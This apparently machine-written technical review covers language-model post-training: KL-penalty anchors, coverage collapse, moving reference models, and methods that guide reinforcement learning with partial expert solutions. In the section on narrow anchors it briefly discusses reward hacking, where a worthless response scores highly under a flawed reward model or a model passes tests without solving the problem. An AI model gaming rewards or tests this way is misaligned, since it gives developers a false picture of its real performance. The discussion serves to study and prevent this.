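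The remedy resembles Wagenmaker and colleagues' idea of adding variety where demonstrations are sparse. A language model could have a similar problem if SFT makes it confident about the next token in contexts the demonstrations don't cover. But pretraining gives a language model much more information than a robot policy cloned from demonstrations has, and Rudner and colleagues did not test language models.

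### Why a wider anchor may not be enough

At $\beta = 0.25$, anchoring to the base model gives the better solution, with 66% C, but training may never reach it because the base model produces C only once in 1,000 draws. This solution is harder to reach than the one anchored to the SFT model. The target-to-reference ratio in Foster and colleagues' worst-case limit is 660 for the base-anchored solution and 77 for the SFT-anchored one.

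Starting from the SFT model but using the base model as the anchor can lower the expected reward. At the start, the SFT model produces B about 70 times as often as the base model does, so the penalty on B is $0.25 \times \ln 70$, or 1.06, which is more than B's reward. The SFT model produces A less often than the base model does, so A gets a bonus of 0.30. If C never appears, training moves toward 64% A and 36% B, and the expected reward falls from the SFT model's 0.70 to 0.36.

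Averaging the two models' probabilities gives an anchor between them. A half-and-half mixture gives every response at least half the probability it has under either model. At $\beta = 0.25$, the ideal solution produces C 7.6% of the time and has an expected reward of 1.05, a small improvement on the SFT anchor. The mixture changes only the penalty, so it does not make C easier to sample.

### How training can lose a response that was easy to find

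These calculations describe the ideal end of training, which a real run may take a very long time to reach. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that a model can start with good coverage and lose it during training even as its average reward rises, a process they call coverage collapse.

One theoretical example applies REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and GRPO, to a single prompt. The best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1/6, so the base model needs six draws on average to produce it. The second-best response has a starting probability of 1/3 and a reward of $1-3\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is how close to the best possible reward the developer wants to get. The remaining half of the probability is spread evenly over at least $1/\varepsilon$ responses with zero reward.

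The model has a separate score for each response. Without a penalty, REINFORCE changes each score by an amount proportional to

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\text{average reward}\big)$$

The average reward starts at about 0.5, and the best response and the runner-up both exceed it by about the same amount. But the runner-up is twice as likely, so its score rises about twice as fast. The bad responses are each so rare that their scores barely move. They lose probability mainly because the runner-up's score rises, and the best response soon loses probability for the same reason. Average reward still goes up, because the runner-up is much better than the bad responses it replaces.

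For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the theorem implies that the expected number of draws needed to get the best response rises from 6 to at least 388 at some point in training. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, it rises to more than 10 billion. Neither unlucky sampling nor shared parameters can explain the collapse, because the calculation uses exact gradients, which average over every possible response, and each response has its own score.

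In this example, however, a model that always gives the runner-up loses only 0.003 in reward at $\varepsilon = 0.001$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the theorem's bound on the number of draws is below the starting value of 6, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any collapse.

To illustrate the problem more clearly, Huang and colleagues lowered the second-best response's reward to 0.8 and the best response's starting probability to 1/16. REINFORCE with a fixed anchor then stayed on a long plateau and reached an average reward of 0.99 after 7,364 steps. This suggests the problem can matter when the rewards differ noticeably, but the delay in this run was far from exponential.

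### Why the penalty does not prevent the collapse

A KL penalty toward the base model should pull a disappearing response's probability back up. But a developer who wants to finish within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward has to use a weak penalty, because a strong one would keep the optimum itself too close to the base model. In the theorem's example, the penalty weight can be at most $3\varepsilon/\ln 4$, which is about 0.002 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

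If the best response has become 1,000 times rarer than it was in the base model, the penalty at that weight adds only about 0.015 to its effective reward. REINFORCE then multiplies this small advantage by the response's probability, which is already tiny. The penalty becomes strong enough to matter only after the model has lost most of its coverage.

A heavier penalty would act sooner, but because the anchor never moves, it would also rule out the large improvement the developer wants.

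### Moving the anchor in small steps

The paper's remedy is to penalize the model heavily for moving away from a reference model, and to update that reference each round. Huang and colleagues call the general method Approximate Policy Mirror Descent (APMD). At the start of each round, the developer copies the current model to use as the reference, then trains the model until it is close to the optimum for that reference.

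If every round reaches its exact optimum, the policy after $T$ rounds is

$$\pi_T(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{T\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Four rounds at $\beta = 1$ therefore end in the same place as one round at $\beta = 0.25$. In the invented example, C's share grows like this:

| Rounds at β = 1 | Starting from the base model | Starting from the SFT model |
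|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 0.10% |
| 4 | 66% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 30% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 76% |

No round makes any response more than 7.4 times as likely, whereas a single round from the base model at $\beta = 0.25$ has to make C 660 times as likely. With exact rounds, the best responses also never become rarer, so later rounds sample them more easily. In the illustration with the 0.8 runner-up, resetting the reference every 100 steps cut the time to reach a reward of 0.99 from 7,364 steps to 2,911, and resetting every 10 steps cut it to 520.

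Resets do not help find C in the first place. Someone who starts from the SFT model still has to find a response with a probability of 0.01%, and then needs nine rounds rather than four to raise its probability above 50%. The theory is about preserving the coverage of whichever model starts reinforcement learning, so it offers no way to restore coverage that SFT has already removed.

### What the proofs require

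Real training does not reach the exact optimum in each round. Theorem 3.1 allows for this by requiring every round to finish within a KL divergence of

$$\frac{1}{64\,C\,T^2\ln(eT)}$$

from its target, where $C$ is the starting model's expected number of draws for an optimal response, averaged over prompts. The final policy's reward then falls short of the best by at most $\beta\ln(2C)/T$.

With $C=6$ and 100 rounds, the allowed divergence is about 0.00000005. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that optimal responses keep at least half their starting probability on 79% of prompts. Huang and colleagues advise solving each round reasonably well, and they contrast this with common recipes, which take one to four gradient steps on each batch before collecting another.

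They also prove that a version of PPO with resets needs samples and gradient steps in proportion to $C/\varepsilon^3$, ignoring logarithms. The proof covers softmax models with fixed features and assumes that the reward is linear in those features. Within each round, a response's probability can still rise to as much as $e^8$, or about 3,000, times its probability under the reference. The theory treats a response as a single choice rather than a sequence of tokens, and it does not cover agents that act over several turns.

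PPO has another safeguard, clipping, which limits how much a response counts when its probability has changed a lot since sampling. In the paper's analysis, clipping reduces the number of samples training needs. It does not replace the penalty, which determines how far away each round's target is.

Some developers were already moving the anchor. According to Huang and colleagues, the recipes for DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL reset the reference periodically, and ProRL's developers reported that a fixed penalty could dominate the loss and slow learning. Moonshot's Kimi K1.5 and K2 use a different loss that also measures changes from the current model. These examples show that resets are practical, mostly for tasks with checked answers, but the recipes differ in too many other ways to tell how much the resets contributed.

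### Changing the reference in DPO

DPO makes the choice of reference easier to test, because developers can change the model in the loss without changing the preference pairs. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models on 64,000 pairs that GPT-4 had scored. They measured results on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own. These are some of the scores with the SFT model as the reference:

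| β | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model before DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | degenerate text |

A penalty lighter than the 0.1 used in earlier recipes for both models helped, but only up to a point. With the reference removed from the loss, Mistral scored at most 12.8, and its answers were about twice as long as those from the best DPO run.

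A light penalty helps partly because DPO rewards a change from the reference, while generation uses the model's actual probabilities. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) treats this as a basic conflict in the method. Before training, the Mistral SFT model gave the better response a higher probability in 43.5% of held-out pairs. After DPO, the figure was 49.5% with a penalty weight of 0.1 and 60.5% with a weight of 0.01.

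To see why, suppose a pair in the invented example prefers C to B, and treat each kind as a single response. The SFT model makes B 7,000 times as likely as C. When DPO starts, the trained model equals the reference, so the factor that scales the update is 0.5 for every pair. Cha and Cho's argument that DPO gives such a pair almost no gradient is therefore wrong at the start. The factor shrinks as C becomes more likely relative to B. When the two are equally likely, it is 0.29 with $\beta=0.1$ but only 0.0001 with $\beta=1$. A heavy penalty therefore nearly stops the learning before C becomes more likely than B.

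Liu and colleagues also tried stronger models as references. Mistral-7B's best score rose from 16.3 to 20.3 with a better chat model from the same family, but fell to 15.4 with the much stronger Llama-3-70B. Tulu-2, which is based on Llama 2, improved slightly with the Llama reference and got worse with the Mistral one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference has to be similar to the model in training. The successful Mistral reference scored 20.6, so the fine-tuned model came close to its reference without passing it. The best penalty weight with this reference was 1, a hundred times the best weight with the SFT model, which fits the theory that a better reference permits a heavier penalty.

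*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) instead moves the reference during training. Its method, TR-DPO, either copies the current model into the reference after a set number of steps or moves the reference's parameters part of the way toward the current model's at every step. Each copy resets the scaling factor to 0.5, so training can keep separating pairs that it had almost stopped learning from.

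TR-DPO raised the win rate on Reddit summaries by 8.4% over ordinary DPO for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 as the judge. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it gained 9.5 points on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard. It also produced higher quality than ordinary DPO at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. For a smaller model, the best blending fractions were around 0.5 to 0.6. At 0.6, versions of the model from five or more steps earlier make up about 1% of the reference, so the anchor does little to restrain the model over the long term.

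Later work has mostly supported moving the reference. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* cites a comparison in which a moving reference beat a fixed one. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) updates the reference after each stage of a curriculum that runs from easy pairs to hard ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes TR-DPO as an option in TRL, a widely used training library.

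In image generation, *Bridging SFT and DPO for Diffusion Model Alignment with Self-Sampling Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that taking all the reference images from the latest checkpoint made training unstable. That experiment changed where the samples came from, whereas TR-DPO keeps the same pairs throughout. TR-DPO therefore avoids this risk, but it also gives labelers no new responses to judge.

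### The case for a narrow anchor

So far the examples have assumed that the reward is right. Suppose the base model also produces a fourth kind of response, D, with a probability of 0.01%. D is worthless, but the reward model gives it a score of 3. SFT has made D a thousand times rarer. At $\beta = 0.25$, the ideal solutions are:

| Anchor | Expected reward without D | D's share | True expected reward with D |
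|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 1.00 | 0.04% | 1.00 |
| Half SFT, half base | 1.05 | 27% | 0.76 |
| Base model | 1.44 | 78% | 0.31 |
| No penalty | 2.00 | 100% | 0 |

The ranking reverses because the penalty does not distinguish C from D. Both are rare and have high scores, and an anchor that makes one easy to reach may do the same for the other. A narrow anchor is therefore sensible when the reward model is unreliable on unusual responses. Reward models based on human preferences often are, because the comparisons contain few examples of either C or D.

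The SFT anchor also protects qualities that the reward leaves out. If the demonstrations taught a model to write clearly and refuse dangerous requests, but the reward measures only whether an answer is correct, the penalty may be all that preserves the clear writing and the refusals. Resetting the anchor weakens this protection because the limits multiply across rounds. A 7.4-fold limit per round allows an almost 3,000-fold change after four rounds, and with enough rounds the result approaches that of training with no penalty.

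This danger is smaller for tasks with checked answers, but a model may still find a way to pass the tests without solving the problem. Some developers drop the penalty for these tasks, and Huang and colleagues cite DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero as successful examples. Yet their own theory makes this look risky, because REINFORCE without a penalty needs more than $10^{25}$ steps in their construction with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and a learning rate of 0.2. These successes suggest that the construction is much harder than typical training problems, or that sampling noise and shared parameters sometimes help.

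When training on human preferences, it is safer to collect new comparisons from the current model and retrain the reward model before each reset of the anchor. Labelers then have a chance to mark D as bad before the next round makes it common. DeepSeekMath used a similar schedule, with a reference reset each time the reward model was retrained. New comparisons cost money, and they help only if D appears often enough for labelers to see it. A developer who cannot afford them has good reason to keep the SFT anchor and accept that C will probably stay rare.

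## Using expert responses to start or guide sampling

Updating the reference model can make a rare response common once the model has sampled it, but does not help the model sample it in the first place. To help with that, developers can keep demonstrations available during optimization and have the model complete one from partway through. Training then reinforces or discourages the part the model wrote.

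In the earlier example of twenty decisions with a 50% chance each, a model that starts from the prompt succeeds about once in a million attempts. If an expert's text supplies the first sixteen decisions, the model gets the other four right about once in 16 attempts. After it has learned those four, the developer can supply only the first twelve, and keep shortening the expert's text until the model starts from the prompt alone.

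This idea is older than language-model assistants. In 2002, Kakade and Langford analyzed how reinforcement learning improves when the learner can restart from a well-chosen spread of states. In 2018, Salimans and Chen used a single human demonstration to train a program on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards. They started the program near the end of the demonstration and moved the starting point earlier as it learned. Restarting is easier with a language model, since the developer only has to put the partial response in its context.

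### Partial responses and a learned reward

Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, apply this idea to human preferences. Their method, DR-PO, starts like ordinary RLHF, with an SFT model and a reward model fitted to comparisons. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a stored response at random and cut it off at a random token.
2. Let the current model write the rest.
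3. Score the result with the reward model and subtract a KL penalty toward the SFT model.
4. Update the model on the tokens it wrote, using PPO or a similar algorithm.

In the theory, both the stored responses and the responses in the comparisons come from the SFT model. The guarantee applies to any comparison policy $\pi^*$ that the SFT model covers, whether or not that policy is optimal. With $V$ for average reward and $H$ for response length, the final policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

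$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \Big(\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{TR}}}+\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{SFT}}}\Big)\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{reward}} \;+\; H\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{ST}}}\;\varepsilon_{\mathrm{value}} \;+\; \text{optimization error}$$

$C_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is the largest target-to-reference probability ratio for whole responses, called $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ earlier. $C_{\mathrm{ST}}$ is the largest such ratio for reaching a partial response and then choosing a particular next token, and it is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{TR}}$. The error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{reward}}$ shrinks as people compare more responses. The error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{value}}$ measures how badly the algorithm predicts the final score from a partial response, and it shrinks with more unlabeled attempts.

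In the invented example, a policy that always writes B has a ratio of 1.4 under the SFT model, while one that writes C 20% of the time has a ratio of 2,000. The guarantee applies to both policies, but the part of the labeling requirement that depends on this ratio is about 1,400 times larger for the second. Coverage is therefore still necessary with resets. Resets make the search computationally manageable, because the algorithm needs only standard fitting procedures and no exploration bonus.

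The remaining constant, $C_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, is the worst ratio for any policy within a certain KL divergence of the SFT model. This resembles the partial coverage that Song and colleagues require for online RLHF, but the allowed divergence can be so large that it is practically no limit. For 50-token responses with a maximum reward of 1, a $C_{\mathrm{ST}}$ of 10 and a target gap of 0.1, the paper's settings allow a divergence of about 8 trillion at each token. The number of comparisons may therefore depend on how well the SFT model covers even terrible responses.

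In their experiments, Chang and colleagues took the partial responses from human-written references instead of the SFT model. This could matter a great deal for rare behavior. In the invented example, only one SFT sample in 10,000 is a C, whereas human references would contain as many Cs as people chose to write. However, the theorem assumes that the partial responses are sampled from the SFT model.

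On Reddit summaries, they trained Pythia-2.8B models and had GPT-4 compare the results with the human references:

| Method | Win rate (%) | KL divergence from SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 31.6 | – |
| DPO | 52.6 | 37.3 |
| PPO | 62.3 | 16.3 |
| DR-PO | 70.2 | 16.8 |

DR-PO gained almost 8 points over PPO at a similar distance from the SFT model. The SFT stage had already used the same human references, so the gain came from using them again in a different way. Without further training, DR-PO also had a win rate of 12.0% on news articles, against 8.5% for PPO. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, GPT-4 rated DR-PO's answers above those of the other methods, with models from 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

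A smaller experiment varied how often training started from a partial reference summary. With one run per setting, the win rate was 60.7% with no such starts, 66.5% when half the attempts used them, 64.3% at three quarters and 68.5% when all did. Still, models that practiced finishing reference summaries wrote better ones from the prompt alone. The summaries were at most 53 tokens long, so no partial start was far from the beginning.

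### Demonstrations as the preferred response

Developers can also keep using demonstrations by putting them into preference pairs. SPIN, a self-play method that Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats each demonstration as the preferred response and a sample from the previous round's model as the rejected one. It applies a loss like DPO's, with that same model as the reference. The researchers reported better benchmark results than they got from DPO with additional preference data from GPT-4.

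SPIN needs no human comparisons, but it assumes that the demonstrator's response is always better than the model's. If every demonstration in the invented example is a B, a sampled C can appear only as a rejected response, and training lowers its probability. Training reaches its optimum when the model's responses have the same distribution as the demonstrations. SPIN is therefore another way of imitating the demonstrators, with the same risk of narrowing what the model can produce.

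*Inverse-RLignment*, by Sun and van der Schaar (2024), instead learns a reward from demonstrations. A reward model that compares human text with model text can succeed by relying on superficial differences in style, which later training can easily exploit. The paper therefore compares samples from two models, treating those from the SFT model as better and those from the initial model as worse.

This removes the difference between human and machine writing, but it can make the reward reinforce SFT's narrowing. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a perfectly fitted reward for such pairs equals the log of the ratio of the SFT model's probability to the initial model's, up to a constant. In the invented example, that is 4.2 for B, −1.2 for A and −2.3 for C. C is the best response, but it gets the lowest reward because SFT made it rarer.

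### Hints that shrink during training

When a program can supply the reward by checking the answer, demonstrations only need to bring the model close enough to a correct answer to earn that reward. *UFT* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2025) does this with hints, the opening parts of human-written solutions. At first, the prompt includes 95% of the available hint on average. That share falls gradually over 300 training steps, and the last 200 steps use no hints.

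UFT also trains on the hint, using a small SFT term that raises the probability of the hint's tokens. The rest of its objective rewards a correct continuation and penalizes divergence from the reference model on the continuation. The objective becomes ordinary SFT when the hint is the whole solution, and ordinary reinforcement learning when there is no hint.

The paper's theory describes a problem as a tree in which each of $H$ steps offers $B$ choices, so there are $B^H$ complete answers, or leaves. Without hints, any algorithm needs to try at least $B^H/4$ leaves on some problem to reach a 50% success rate. With hints, the number is on the order of

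$$\frac{B\,H^5(\log B)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap in reward between a correct answer and the next best outcome. In the experiments, a correct answer earned 1 and a correctly formatted wrong one earned 0.1, so $\Delta = 0.9$. With four choices per step, the formulas give:

| Steps | Minimum without hints | With hints, leaving out constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 262,144 | about 950,000 |
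| 20 | about 275 billion | about 30 million |

Ignoring constants, hints offer no advantage at 10 steps but a roughly 9,000-fold advantage at 20. With constants included, the theorem allows about 5 trillion leaves at 20 steps if the reference model starts with equal probabilities, which is more than the minimum without hints. The guarantee is better than that minimum only from 23 steps onward.

The algorithm needs less exploration because it starts attempts at every point along the correct path, which lets it learn each choice separately. The likelihood term isn't responsible for this reduction, since the theorem only sets an upper limit on that term's weight. The comparison is also odd because the algorithm already has a correct solution to the theorem's one problem and could copy it without trying any leaves. The theorem therefore explains why a good starting point reduces exploration,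 but it has little bearing on solving new problems.

On new problems, the likelihood term was important for small models. Shrinking hints alone worked better than R³, an earlier method that samples hint lengths uniformly throughout training, but not as well as SFT followed by reinforcement learning. For Llama-3.2-1B, shrinking hints alone worked worse than SFT alone. Adding the likelihood term brought small models to about the level of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model with too little relevant knowledge needs to learn from the solution itself, because a reward for the final answer gives it too little information.

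### Human openings for hard problems

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, put the openings of human solutions in the prompt instead of training the model on those solutions. They selected mathematics problems that the instruction-trained model Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening of a human solution from which the model could succeed at least once. If no opening worked, they picked a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. The model then practiced on an equal mix of the original problems and versions that included the opening and an instruction to continue from it.

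Researchers first tried to improve exploration without expert text. Rewarding more random token choices made the model's output increasingly random, but the model did not solve many more problems. Allowing larger updates toward rare tokens had a similar effect, and optimizing pass@k directly did worse than ordinary training. Optimizing pass@k can spread reward among different attempts, but it gives the model nothing to learn from when every attempt fails.

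These are the scores on the hard training problems, in percent, without any opening in the prompt:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 |
| POPE on hard problems | 15.5 | 42.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1,000 easy problems added | 2.2 | 25.1 |
| POPE, 1,000 easy problems added | 14.0 | 36.4 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made considerable progress on its own, so many of these problems were not completely out of reach. A model that fails a problem 128 times in a row could still have up to a 2.3% chance of solving it on each attempt, at the 95% confidence level. POPE's advantage on the hard problems alone was 2 points with one attempt and 10 points with sixteen.

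The advantage of using openings was much larger when the training set also contained easy problems, as most training sets do. Easy problems produce rewards from the beginning, so their updates dominate and progress on hard problems stalls. Qu and colleagues call this ray interference, a term from earlier work on reinforcement learning. Openings help because they let hard problems produce rewards early too.

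Gains on new problems were smaller and depended on the benchmark. When training included the 1,000 easy problems, POPE and ordinary reinforcement learning both scored about 62% on AIME 2025 with a single attempt. On the harder HMMT 2025 competition, POPE scored 40.5% and ordinary reinforcement learning scored 37.0%.

### Reusing the model's own rare successes

The text can come from the starting model instead of a person. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, had that model attempt each hard problem until it produced one correct solution. They made three openings from that solution by cutting it at random points between 40% and 80% of its length. Their method, PrefixRL, trains on the original problem both alone and with each opening. Like POPE, it updates the model only on what the model writes after the opening.

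This works because a solution often depends on one unlikely step. In several of the problems studied, success stayed near zero with longer openings until the opening included the main idea, then jumped. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts contains a success only 0.6% of the time. If it succeeds 20% of the time after a certain opening, a batch of eight attempts from that opening contains a success 83% of the time. The developer does the search once and can reuse the result.

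PrefixRL is still limited by poor coverage, because some model has to find the first correct solution. POPE, by contrast, can use ideas that the model would almost never produce, as long as a human has written them down and the model can follow them. PrefixRL can also use solutions from another model. Openings from Qwen3-4B-Instruct worked about as well for a Llama model as the Llama model's own, even though they were less typical of its style.

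Setlur and colleagues included the computation used for the initial search when they compared methods. PrefixRL reached a given accuracy on the training problems with about half the computation of the best alternative, which was SFT on the same solutions followed by reinforcement learning. With the same total computation, its final accuracy was 45 percentage points higher with a Llama model and 30 points higher with a Qwen model. On AIME 2025, the Llama model's first-attempt accuracy was 12 points higher.

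Theorem 3.2 shows that practicing on partial solutions does not change the goal of training, provided some available model can write all the stored solutions exactly. Under that condition, any model that is best on the combined set of original problems and problems with partial solutions supplied is also best on the original problems. The theorem does not cover models that are still short of that optimum. A model that has learned only to finish partial solutions scores better on the combined set without necessarily doing any better from the prompt alone.

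### Learning to finish without learning to begin

That possibility is the main objection to guided sampling. Suppose a model needs a particular idea to solve a problem, comes up with it once in 10,000 attempts, and solves the problem 10% of the time when it has the idea. Practice with the idea already in the prompt might raise that 10% to 90%. But on the original prompt, which lacks the idea, the model's success rate would rise only from 0.001% to 0.009%, and a developer would still almost never see a correct answer.

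Qu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models get around this by going back over their work. A model that continues from a human-written opening often restates an earlier step, checks it or starts again. It therefore learns what to do in situations close to the original problem, including some it can reach by itself.

To test this explanation, they told the model not to repeat, paraphrase or mention anything in the opening. Training with this instruction improved performance when the opening was present but reduced pass@32 when the opening was absent. In one example they examined, the model trained with the usual instruction also used more of the human solution's ideas when working from the original prompt.

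This is good evidence that restating the opening helps transfer, although the new instruction may have changed the model's reasoning in other ways. Restating also makes the difference between POPE and training on expert text less clear, because when the model repeats a human's step in its own response, reinforcement learning also reinforces that step.

PrefixRL tests the objection more directly. In one experiment, Setlur and colleagues trained only on partial solutions, never on the original problems. Performance improved first for partial solutions of about the same length as those in training, then for shorter ones, and eventually for the original problems. They call this transfer back-generalization. When training used only very long partial solutions, the improvement took much longer to reach the original problems, though it was measurable after 800 steps.

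They also found that the model did more than copy the openings. More than half the partial solutions to one problem mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and the model initially used it in about 90% of its continuations. As training went on, the model used it less and turned to a theorem of Dirichlet's that had appeared in fewer than 2% of its responses. The same shift occurred when it worked from the original prompt alone. Finishing partial solutions had apparently changed which strategies the model preferred, so it no longer needed to reproduce the opening.

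In another experiment, researchers put one problem and its solution in the prompt and trained the model to solve a second problem that called for the same strategy. The model reached 63% pass@4 on the second problem and 60% on the first, which it had not been asked to solve. Training on the first problem alone reached only 18%. Pairing unrelated problems gave no such benefit. These detailed experiments involve only a few problems, so they show that transfer can happen but not how often.

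Both groups used models that already wrote long chains of reasoning. A model that gives short answers and never revisits a step may transfer less. The only evidence for open-ended writing is indirect and comes from DR-PO's short summaries, where the reward model scored the complete text.

### Treating completions as someone else's text

In a guided sample, the model chooses every token after the opening itself, so POPE and PrefixRL treat the continuation as an ordinary on-policy sample during training. Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MOER* that this is wrong if the aim is to improve responses to the original prompt. The opening leads the model into situations it would rarely reach on its own, and in their measurements the model assigned lower probabilities to its continuations than to its ordinary responses.

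MOER has the model continue from the opening of an expert response by DeepSeek-R1. The opening is at first the expert's full reasoning, then gradually shrinks to 10% of it. If the continuation leads to a wrong answer, the method replaces it with the complete expert solution. It trains on both the opening and the continuation, using a form of the SFT loss that gives unlikely tokens less weight. Tokens to which the model gives at least a 10% probability get full weight, apart from a factor for how well the response did. Below that, the weight falls in proportion to the probability, so a token at 1% gets a tenth of the usual weight. This makes training more stable, but it slows learning of the rare tokens that the model most needs to make more likely.

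The fallback to the full solution mattered more than how MOER classified the continuation. Without the fallback, the average mathematics score fell from 49.1 to 46.2 and training eventually collapsed. When the researchers treated continuations as ordinary samples, the score was 48.9, but responses became too long late in training. The gap in accuracy with and without an opening shrank over time, which is further evidence against the transfer objection.

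Zhong and colleagues also describe a related method, BREAD, which starts new attempts from intermediate steps of an expert solution. Another, Prefix-RFT, starts from randomly chosen openings and trains only on the expert tokens where the model is most uncertain. In their tests, Prefix-RFT scored 44.3 in mathematics, slightly below ordinary reinforcement learning at 45.5. They attribute the lower score to its wrong continuations, which provide no useful expert guidance.

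Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When All Rollouts Fail*, are also concerned that a model may come to depend on a hint it won't have later. Their method, PICO, therefore shows the expert solution only to a teacher model. The teacher and student read the same partial response, and each lists its most likely next tokens. The student then samples from the tokens on both lists, in proportion to the probabilities it gave them.

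PICO does this only after all eight ordinary attempts at a problem have failed. If the guided attempt is correct, it replaces one of the failures. The method also widens the teacher's list until the shared tokens reach a minimum total probability under the student. If widening the list isn't enough, the student chooses the token alone. Wang and colleagues report that guided attempts produced a correct response in up to 80% of groups where every ordinary attempt had failed, and that PICO outperformed both standard reinforcement learning and earlier methods with expert data.

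To account for the teacher's influence, PICO uses an importance ratio, which compares the probability of a token under the student with its probability under the guided procedure. If the shared tokens have a total probability $Z_t$ under the student, the ratio for each token is

$$\hat r_t = Z_t\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the student at the time of sampling. If $Z_t$ is 0.95, the token starts with a weight of 0.95, which is a small correction. But the corrections multiply over a response. After 500 tokens at 0.95, the student's probability of writing the response is only about $7\times10^{-12}$ times its probability under the guided procedure.

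An exact correction would give the whole response that tiny weight and cancel nearly all the benefit of guidance. Correcting each token separately keeps the benefit but no longer gives the exact gradient for the student's ordinary performance. Setlur and colleagues faced the same tradeoff when they tried training directly on stored solutions. They rejected full-response weights because the gradients would have been too noisy. When they used separate token weights, some as small as 0.001, the gradient eventually spiked and training collapsed. PrefixRL avoids the correction by not training on the stored text, but it relies on transfer instead.

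### Comparisons with SFT before reinforcement learning

If guided sampling can replace SFT, it should do at least as well as SFT followed by reinforcement learning. UFT and MOER allow this comparison on average benchmark accuracy:

| Test | Reinforcement learning only | SFT, then reinforcement learning | Guided method |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFT, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.3 | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| UFT, Qwen2.5-3B | 32.2 | 17.3 | 30.9 |
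| UFT, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| MOER, mathematics | 45.5 | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| MOER, other subjects | 57.3 | 44.8 | 59.0 |

SFT helped most where reinforcement learning had few successful responses to learn from, as with the smallest Qwen model and the Llama model. For the larger Qwen model, SFT on short human solutions hurt performance a lot, and UFT avoided most of that loss. With Llama-3.2-3B, however, UFT did slightly worse than SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

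In MOER's tests, SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored within a point of the guided method on mathematics but 14 points lower in other subjects. Guidance in these tests did more to prevent forgetting than to improve the demonstrated skill.

SFT looks much worse in POPE's comparison. Fine-tuning on the full human solutions left pass@1 on the hard problems at 2.0%, compared with 13.6% for reinforcement learning alone, and lowered the AIME 2025 score from 48% to 34%. Fine-tuning on only the human openings, followed by the model's own correct continuations, raised the hard-problem score to 5.1%. The paper is inconsistent about whether these scores include later reinforcement learning. In a separate test, it reports that reinforcement learning after SFT on the openings and continuations solved almost no more problems than reinforcement learning alone.

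But this was an unusually hard test for SFT. The model already knew how to reason at length, and the fine-tuning data was a small set of human solutions in a very different style. With more passes over the data, the model memorized the solutions and its responses lost variety, while with fewer it could not reliably write in either style. These results are a good reason not to fine-tune a capable reasoning model on a few hundred textbook-style answers, but they are weak evidence about the first SFT stage of a base model.

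In the PrefixRL experiments, SFT on about 1,000 correct solutions in the model's own style made the first attempt more accurate after reinforcement learning. However, pass@64 began to fall after about 100 steps, which Setlur and colleagues attribute to the loss of variety during SFT. They note that a larger set of solutions would reduce the problem but take more resources to collect. MOER's SFT comparison used about 46,000 expert solutions, which may be why SFT came so close in mathematics.

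None of these papers tests guided sampling as a replacement for SFT when people judge the responses. Chang and colleagues used DR-PO only on models that had already gone through SFT. Starting a base model partway through a human summary might teach it to finish summaries well, since the partial summary would already show the right format and style. But the model would still have to learn to begin a summary from the prompt alone.
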